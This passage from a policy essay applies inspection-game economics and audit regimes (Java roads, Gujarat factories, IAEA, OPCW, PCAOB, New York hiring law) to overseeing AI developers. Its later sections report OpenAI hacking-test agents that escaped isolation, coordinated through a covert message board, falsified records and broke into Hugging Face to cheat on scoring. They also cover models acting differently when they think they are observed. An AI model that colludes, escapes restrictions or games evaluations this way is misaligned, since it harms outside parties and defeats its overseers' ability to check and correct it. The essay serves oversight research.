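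The researchers changed assignment, payment and back-checks together, so the main result cannot show which mattered most. A policymaker who copies only the central fund might get a much smaller benefit. Back-checks also require a measurement that a second team can repeat. This is feasible for chimney pollution or a capability test on a stored model, but not for a judgment about a company's safety culture.

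### More inspections or better-chosen ones

The same researchers also worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to inspect a random group of factories more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that the regulator cited these factories for more violations but was no more likely to identify extreme polluters or impose costly penalties. Average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

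The usual inspections were more effective because officials used their own judgment to choose factories and often picked the worst polluters. Many of the additional visits went to factories that the regulator was unlikely to punish severely. Inspections in Gujarat were therefore not all equally threatening, although the deterrence condition assumes that they are.

The result is compatible with Olken's because the two experiments changed different things. In Java, villages went from almost no chance of an audit to a certain one, with the results read out to their neighbors, whereas factories in Gujarat received more visits from a regulator that still reserved its serious penalties for extreme cases. If an AI regulator imposes the $1 billion penalty for only one in ten of the breaches it finds, the expected penalty is $100 million even when it inspects every report, which is half the developer's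 gain. More inspections would not deter the developer unless the regulator also imposed the penalty more often.

The result also suggests that laws requiring a fixed number of random inspections may weaken deterrence if those inspections use up the staff who would otherwise follow promising leads. A safer law would set a modest minimum of random inspections and leave the inspector enough staff to carry out others at its own discretion.

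### When laboratory inspectors can cut back

The field experiments cannot settle the dispute over whether larger penalties deter, because the researchers decided who would be inspected. The auditors in Java could not choose to skip inspections when they expected honesty. In laboratory inspection games, the players make that choice.

In the two laboratory experiments by Rauhut and Junker, larger penalties led inspectors to inspect less often, as Tsebelis predicted. They also reduced cheating, which he predicted would not change. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to players who learn slowly and make imperfect decisions. Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory subjects also responded less sharply than the theory predicts, so partial responses appeared in both the laboratory and the Javanese villages.

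This finding could still apply to AI developers, even though they can hire people to calculate the odds, because the effect of a larger penalty would disappear only if the inspector also calculated well and inspected less often.

Researchers can also study such games with AI systems as players. In an experiment in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one AI model wrote computer programs and a second looked for errors in them. Both models were trained with rewards, and a separate program repeatedly updated those rewards based on the results.

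On programming problems, this method reduced "hallucinations", or confidently wrong answers, by 52% compared with the best alternatives tested. On a separate benchmark, it reduced them by 32% compared with fixed rewards. When the researchers trained the first model without the second, it declined to answer almost every problem. The model avoided errors but was useless, much like a penalty so severe that honest companies leave the market.

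The experiment supports changing an auditor's rewards as behavior changes instead of fixing them once. It provides little evidence about how executives respond to fines, since the models do not respond to gains and losses as a company would. A real rule-setter also could not adjust fines after every few thousand rounds of play.

The theory in the same paper adds a cost that the simple inspection game leaves out, a loss to the auditor whenever it troubles someone who has done nothing wrong. If w is that loss and an inspection always finds a breach that is there, the equilibrium breach rate becomes

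q = (k + w) / (B + w)

With k = $2 million and B = $100 million, the breach rate is 2% when w is zero. It rises to 6.7% when w is $5 million, meaning that each inspection of an honest AI developer brings the inspector complaints and political trouble equivalent to a $5 million loss. Parliaments and courts that want inspections to deter breaches should therefore avoid blaming an inspector merely for finding nothing.

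### From villages and factories to AI developers

The hypothetical developer's gain of $200 million is more than 20,000 times the budget of a typical Javanese road. A developer with that much to gain can afford to pay people to hide a breach, and lawyers to argue that a suspicious finding is only a procedural lapse. An inspector of AI developers would therefore probably achieve lower detection rates than those in these studies for similar effort.

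Breaches were also easier to define. Engineers can measure how much rock is in a road and whether a chimney's emissions exceed the limit. AI developers' commitments can be much vaguer, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

Theft fell gradually in Java partly because hundreds of villages differed in their circumstances, but a handful of AI developers facing similar competition may gain similar amounts from a breach. If so, a small shortfall in the expected penalty could lead most of them to cheat at once. This is another reason to set the inspection probability well above the calculated minimum.

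It also makes a good experiment with AI developers very difficult. Suppose five of ten developers receive frequent inspections, which cut their chance of a breach from 60% to 10%. The result would be statistically significant by the usual standard only if the number of developers in breach differed by at least four between the two groups. Even with an effect this large, that would happen only about 22% of the time.

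Randomizing over commitments instead of companies would give a larger sample, but a developer that knows which commitments will be inspected more often could move its breaches to the others. The inspected commitments would then look better and the others worse, which would exaggerate the benefit of inspection. Olken faced a milder version of this problem, because officials might expect auditors who came to a neighboring village to visit theirs too, so he assigned whole subdistricts together. There may be too few AI companies to form separate groups for comparison.

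Any such trial would also need a measure of breaches that is independent of the inspectors. More inspections can raise the number of breaches found while the true number falls, so the inspectors' count could make a successful policy look like a failure. Olken avoided this by using engineers who worked separately from the auditors. A rough equivalent for capability reports would be a second team that retests stored copies of all the models, inspected or not.

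## What inspection regimes in other fields have done

Governments have run large inspection programs for decades without randomizing them for research. With no control group, their records cannot show how much cheating the inspections prevented. The records are still useful for learning whether inspectors used their powers and what happened when money or political support ran short.

The programs also differ in what leads to an inspection. Nuclear inspectors follow a schedule based on how dangerous the material is. Chemical weapons inspectors can also respond to an accusation. The US regulator of auditors inspects large audit firms more often than small ones. New York City enforces its law on hiring software mostly by responding to complaints.

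### How nuclear inspectors decide when to come

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around how much material a nuclear weapon requires and how quickly a country could turn that material into a weapon. Its traditional planning figures are 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. If the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, inspectors aim to detect a loss within about a month. They allow three months for material inside spent reactor fuel, because a country would first have to separate it chemically, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

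A schedule like this does not require an estimate of G. Nobody can estimate what a government gains from a bomb, and the agency cannot fine a government. It tries to warn other countries while they still have time to act. An AI inspector could similarly ask how long a breach takes to cause irreversible harm. If training a prohibited model takes three months, an annual visit has only a one-in-four chance of falling within that period, but with visits every three months, one always will.

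Inspectors save work by checking a random sample of items. Suppose a store holds 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and a country empties four of them to get 8 kg. Let N be the number of containers, j the number with material missing, and β the chance of overlooking all of those that the inspector will accept. The sample must contain about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/j))

containers. A 90% chance of finding an empty one requires 219 checks, a 50% chance requires 80, and a 20% chance requires 27. But the country could instead take 0.1 kg from each of 80 containers. A sample of 13 would then have a 90% chance of including one of them, but a quick check would probably not reveal that 5% of its contents had gone. Inspectors therefore need many quick checks and a few precise measurements. An AI developer could likewise leave out one safeguard entirely or weaken dozens of them slightly.

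The International Atomic Energy Agency uses short-notice random inspections at some plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, because much of the material arrives and leaves between scheduled visits. The operator declares its receipts and shipments before it knows whether inspectors will come, and keeps the material on site for an agreed time so that inspectors can compare it with the declarations. A few visits can deter false declarations about everything that passes through the plant, because the operator cannot correct a declaration after learning of a visit. Daily sealed logs of an AI developer's training jobs would have the same advantage.

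In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, a little more than two per site. Nuclear Engineering International gives similar totals for 2023 and reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, or about eleven days per site. By June 2025, 191 countries had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025). The agency no longer draws a conclusion about countries that keep an outdated version of the agreement for small holdings of nuclear material, because that version limits what inspectors can do there. AI inspectors should likewise report what they could not check, so that readers don't assume it passed.

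These figures measure how much inspecting is done, but not whether it prevents diversion. If inspectors find few diversions, it may be because inspections deter them, because most governments never wanted a bomb, or because inspectors missed some. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards, so there is no good comparison group. The clearest evidence is of a failure in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons program before 1991, much of it at undeclared sites, while inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. Sampling declared items gave no protection against work at undeclared sites, just as sampling registered chips cannot expose a training run on hidden ones.

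### A right to inspect that no country used

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose routine inspections check what countries have declared. According to the American Chemical Society, by June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries and visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The society describes these visits as cooperative.

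Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which may cover undeclared sites. The treaty's annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the OPCW's director-general to send a team as soon as possible after such a request. The country can also ask for clarification and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, request a special session of all the members, without giving up its right to a challenge inspection.

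No country requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 24 years. In the first five, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied, but never requested an inspection. In April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes against Syria over chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead.

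The usual explanations concern the drawbacks for the country that requests an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused may retaliate with a request of its own. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation. The inspection may also miss a real violation. Suppose a government is 70% sure that another country is cheating, and an inspection would prove a real violation 40% of the time. The inspection then has a 72% chance of finding nothing. If it finds nothing, the chance of a violation is still 58%, but the accused country would say it had been cleared.

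The accuser bears these burdens alone, while all members benefit when inspectors expose a violation. The Javanese villagers who defended their own wages but not the quality of the road faced a similar problem.

The United States accused another government of cheating and still did not request an inspection, so it is hard to believe that the right went unused because the threat of it deterred all cheating. If countries requested inspections once every eight years on average, the chance of going 24 years without a request would be only about 5%. A government planning a violation could therefore reasonably expect that nobody would demand an inspection, although it would still have to worry about intelligence agencies and sanctions.

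The plan for American and Chinese inspectors in each other's AI laboratories also relies on challenge inspections to find secret projects. It would be safer to let the inspectorate start these visits itself when, for example, electricity use does not match declared computing. A lottery could add a few visits each year, so that a visit would not always imply an accusation. Companies, unlike governments, might request too many inspections, because a company could delay a competitor's release by accusing it. A deposit that the accuser loses if the request is baseless would discourage this.

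### When an overseer finds fewer failures

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the private firms that audit US public companies. By law, the frequency depends on a firm's size. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) explains that the board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones once every three years. In March 2025, the PCAOB referred to eight annually inspected firms besides the six largest.

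The board reviews only some of each firm's audits. It selects most of them based on risk and some at random, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). In 2025, it reviewed 64 audits at each of the "Big Four" firms, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton. The table shows the share of these audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion.

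| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The Big Four's combined rate of deficient audits rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and then fell.

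EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), may have become more lenient. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement in 2025 at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members. The board had also lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant. Firms can contest findings before publication, and the board can change the report without telling the public what it removed.

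The post describes this explanation as speculative. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which is easier to explain by better auditing or more lenient inspection across all firms than by favoritism toward the four largest.

The published rate alone cannot show whether audits have improved or inspections have become softer, because it is the product of the true share of deficient audits and the inspectors' detection rate. If 25% of the reviewed audits are deficient and inspectors detect 80% of those, the published rate is 20%. It falls to 8% if either firms reduce their deficient audits to 10% or the detection rate drops to 32%. In the running example, a drop in d from 0.8 to 0.32 raises the minimum inspection probability from 25% to 62.5%. An AI regulator that mistook softer inspections for better behavior could therefore reduce inspections when it needed to increase them.

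Changes in how inspectors choose files can have the same effect. Suppose 20% of a firm's risky audits and 5% of its other audits are deficient. If three-quarters of the inspected files are risky, the published deficiency rate is about 16%. If only a quarter are risky, it is about 9%, although the firm's work is the same. Publishing the results for randomly chosen files separately would avoid this problem. A second team could also re-inspect some old files to see whether standards had changed, and an overseer could compare inspection results with later corrections to companies' accounts.

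It is also hard to tell whether annual inspections work better than inspections every three years. The average deficiency rate in 2023 was 46% for all firms and 26% for the Big Four, which are inspected annually but also have more money and staff. Comparing firms with 95 clients to firms with 105 would be more informative, although few firms are that close to the cutoff for annual inspections.

The law binds the board to a set number of inspection visits, but the SEC can still change who runs the board and how much it may spend. Rules for inspecting AI developers would therefore need to protect the independence of the people who decide what counts as a finding, as well as the inspectors' budget.

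### A law that waits for complaints

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

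For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024, covering 116 audits.

These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing report may mean that an employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. If 10% of the 391 employers had a covered tool, the 18 published reports would mean that 46% of those with a covered tool complied with the publication rule, but the rate would be only 8% if 60% of the employers had one. *Null Compliance* calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

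Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators usually suspect discrimination. Employers may have chosen fair tools, but some may have withheld bad results because a published audit could help someone sue them. Published safety tests of AI models could look too favorable for the same reason.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. These companies had all published audits, so employers that published none may well be worse.

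Complaints helped little. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the city received very few. In the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Job seekers also have trouble recognizing a violation when they cannot see how an employer uses its software.

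A rough calculation shows how weak such enforcement can be. Suppose job seekers try to report one violation in five, a quarter of their complaints reach the department, and the department recognizes one in 17 of the violations it examines. The chance that a violation leads to a finding is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 1/17, or about 0.3%. The maximum fines for one violation a day for a year total $547,500, so the expected penalty is about $1,600. This assumes all 17 potential problems were real, but if only five were, the expected penalty would still be less than $5,500.

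*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

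Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and that it listed algorithmic decision-making among its priorities.

New York's experience adds to the case for inspecting AI developers when they claim an exemption. Developers should also have to file the claim with their reasons, so that an inspector can tell an exempt developer from one that has simply done nothing.

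### Few large subjects or many small ones

A tax office or an employment agency oversees thousands or millions of people and companies. It cannot know them all well, so it depends on random checks, complaints and reports from third parties such as employers. Each violation usually does limited harm, and the agency has enough cases to estimate how common violations are. Nuclear inspectors have far fewer sites to cover, so they can learn how each one works and return regularly, but a single successful diversion of nuclear material could be disastrous.

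Frontier AI developers mostly resemble the nuclear case. They are few, they can afford frequent inspections, and a serious breach could harm many other people. An inspector can therefore plan for each developer separately instead of relying on an average rate of compliance. But a developer this important can also put pressure on its inspector, as the suspicions about the PCAOB illustrate.

AI developers are more like New York's employers in that they often have a say in what their commitments mean. Chips and computing records are easier to measure than dangerous abilities, so nuclear inspection methods are better suited to limits on training than to promises about how a model will behave.

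Governments also have to decide whether to do the checking themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, medical software, telecommunications and accounting. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where violations could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in writing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

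AI scores high on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings or concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They think private auditors under public supervision can handle most governance and security reviews, along with simpler external tests.

This division of work seems reasonable, but the study does not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. Governments may have taken over the checking in dangerous industries because it worked better, or because voters demanded it after accidents, and nine cases are too few to tell which. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence for making auditors independent of the companies they audit, but its auditors were private, so a government could get some of the same benefit by assigning and paying private auditors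 itself.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They scale the staff numbers of other regulators to the AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. This method is crude because a developer's revenue can double without increasing the number of models inspectors have to test.

Counting the investigations gives a similar number, however. Stein and colleagues assume that investigating one threat may require up to a dozen auditors. If five developers each release three major models a year, and auditors examine each model for five threats, they must complete 75 investigations a year. If each investigation took twelve auditors three months, the work would occupy 225 full-time auditors. If each took one month, 75 would be enough.

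## Outside inspections of AI developers in 2026

Staffing estimates like these depend on how long an inspection takes and how much it finds. In 2026, a few outsiders inspected AI developers from the inside. Their work gives some real values for the inspection cost k, but much less information about the detection rate d. The best-documented case is the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face.

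### What triggered the Hugging Face investigation

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) has to break into a program through one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat.

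OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI had before agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal store of software packages as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the messages were.

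Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until July 20, after a further alert led staff to a set of stolen Hugging Face credentials. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation.

The monitoring tools had detected the agents in June, but the staff underestimated what they saw. A company can therefore be much less likely to act on a breach than its software is to detect one. The incident that triggered the outside investigation was also unusually hard to hide, because another company had suffered the damage and announced it. OpenAI's chronology mentions no outside investigation after agents took over the company's own software store in June.

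METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally like independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. Inspectors would also need the underlying alerts, because a company could otherwise avoid an investigation by classifying an incident as minor, as OpenAI's staff in effect did in June, apparently in good faith.

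### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the work. OpenAI gave them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They interviewed nine researchers and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

The extra visits improved the findings. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. During that visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organized much of the cheating.

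Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to other AI agents. These AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summarized an attempt to tamper with Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

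GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did this reading, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign of deception in the model's analysis but could not rule it out. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Investigators could reduce the risk of collusion by giving a sample of the transcripts to an unrelated model that they run on their own machines. Running the model themselves would also keep OpenAI's data away from its rivals.

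The investigators also listed what they could not establish. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skillful ones.

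OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covers the events before and after the attack. But METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened in May and June.

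### What an inspection costs

METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR took no payment. If the three investigators worked full-time from July 29 until they published on August 26, and each cost $500,000 a year, the figure used earlier, their labor cost about $115,000. Having AI agents do the reading therefore cost more than the investigators' labor, at least at the price OpenAI charges its customers.

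OpenAI's staff also had to answer questions and collect data. If this took ten employees two weeks each, at $1 million a year per employee, it cost another $385,000 and brought k to about $0.9 million. That is less than half the $2 million in the running example, but this inspection covered only one incident and a narrow set of questions.

Narrower inspections cost less. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks, or about $58,000 of labor, looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses.

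These figures exclude the costs of delayed releases and exposed secrets, which could easily exceed all the others combined. Funding the inspectors seems less of a problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough for nearly 80 investigations at $0.9 million each if it spent the money on nothing else. Qualified people are harder to find. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

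### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same at his company and spoke of "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. It also presented these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies.

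| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and its monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run; the monitoring assessment is only provisionally agreed |
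| Transluce | gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's six people would cost $1 million for the four months at $500,000 a year each, excluding computing costs. Of these inspections, this one's cost is closest to the running example's k of $2 million.

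*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

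Critics argue that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

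OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defense of starting with a pilot, and the assessors do receive unreleased models and training records that outsiders rarely see. But Altman himself set a standard when he promised access to what an employee can see, and the terms do not meet it.

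OpenAI picked all four assessors, though some are probably more independent than others. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as a check on the company.

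### What Anthropic has done

Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish their findings and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could still redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings it disliked. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in October. METR's staff get office space, hardware and the use of internal systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures.

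This comes closer to the September pledge than OpenAI's terms do. Anthropic lists what its staff must withhold and leaves the rest open, whereas OpenAI approves people and materials individually. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's latest risk report on October 20 and November 5. It had reviewed Anthropic reports before, so these reviews alone do not show how much the new access has added.

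Closer access may also make inspectors less willing to criticize. Chiodo warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". If Anthropic's terms help METR see twice as many breaches but make it half as likely to report each one, d stays the same. Rotating inspectors would help, as it would with permanent government inspectors.

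### How limits on access lower the detection rate

Each restriction hides a different kind of breach. The effects in the table are inferences from the terms, since nobody has measured them.

| Limit on access | Effect on d |
|---|---|
| Agreed dates, questions or training runs | zero for breaches outside them |
| No chance to run the main model | lower for behavior that only new tests would reveal |
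| Approved staff only | lower for breaches that only other employees know about |
| No internal chat | lower for problems that staff discuss but never write up |
| Reliance on AI agents to read records | lower for subtle breaches, and for any that the reading agents excuse |
| Redactions and unconfirmed statements | unchanged for the inspector, lower for everyone who reads the report |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported that its agents tried to break out of their restrictions as early as May 8 and were still breaking into its systems on July 19, a span of 73 days. METR's data came almost entirely from seven of those days. If a breach was equally likely on any of the 73 days, even a perfect search of that data would have had only about a 10% chance of finding it.

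In the running example, suppose an inspector with an employee's access would find 80% of breaches, half of them only through internal chat or unapproved staff. Without those sources, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and either the inspection probability or the penalty must double to keep deterrence the same.

| Detection rate | Minimum inspection probability with a $1 billion penalty | Minimum penalty with a 25% inspection probability |
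|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | $1 billion |
| 0.4 | 50% | $2 billion |
| 0.2 | 100% | $4 billion |
| 0.1 | cannot deter | $8 billion |

More access can also save money. The expected cost of inspecting a report at the minimum rate is p × k, which equals k × G / (d × F). If G and F are fixed, this cost depends only on k / d, so access that doubles d is worth having unless it more than doubles k. Reading internal chat is very unlikely to double the inspectors' bill, but it could double k if the messages contain many trade secrets. That risk is the strongest argument for OpenAI's restrictions.

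The doubling rule assumes that inspectors miss breaches at random. But an inspector who is allowed to examine only one training run will never find a breach in another, no matter how many inspections they make. A developer that knows these limits can commit its breach outside them, where d is zero and no penalty can deter it. Inspectors should therefore choose part of the scope themselves after the developer has committed to its records, for the same reason that they should choose which reports to check after receiving them all.

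The effect of redactions depends on who imposes the penalty. Customers who punish a developer by going elsewhere can respond only to what they can read in the report. If half the breaches that Apollo finds depend on employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm, the public learns of breaches at half Apollo's detection rate, although a reported refusal to confirm would itself be a warning sign. Sending a regulator an unredacted copy would restore the full rate for official penalties without publishing any secrets.

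The models under test can also reduce d. Krywko reports that Transluce found frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to work at AI companies. An inspector who tests a model from inside the developer's offices should therefore make some tests look like ordinary use.

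### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Inspectors who cannot read internal messages depend more on what employees tell them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff who examined their phones saw that some had set their messages with this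 person to disappear.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni, who had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, denied leaking intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three said they had been raising concerns about new model designs that might be harder to monitor.

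Korbak's account names METR as the recipient. OpenAI's published statements do not identify the recipient or the information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers leaked trade secrets, did their jobs, or both. Disappearing messages are consistent with either a leak or ordinary caution.

The dismissals can discourage tip-offs whichever account is true, because other employees know no more than the public about what was allowed. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In the earlier example of a breach known to ten people, fear cut the chance of a tip-off from 40% to just under 10%. With a $1 billion penalty and d = 1, tip-offs alone would deter the breach at the higher rate, but at the lower rate the inspector must also randomly visit about 11.5% of the cases without a tip-off.

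OpenAI's rules for its new assessors could reduce tip-offs further. An employee who is not on the approved list cannot tell Apollo anything of substance without OpenAI's knowledge, and few people will report their employer under those conditions. A developer can protect its secrets while discouraging fewer tip-offs by listing in advance what staff may not share and authorizing them to discuss everything else with inspectors. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this, but it excludes model architectures, the subject that worried the dismissed researchers. A separate inspector with tighter security may have to cover architectures.

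### What a few voluntary inspections can establish

The inspections of 2026 show that outsiders can study a developer's unreleased models and raw transcripts within weeks, for between tens of thousands of dollars and a few million. Outsiders also found things the developer had missed, such as the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system.

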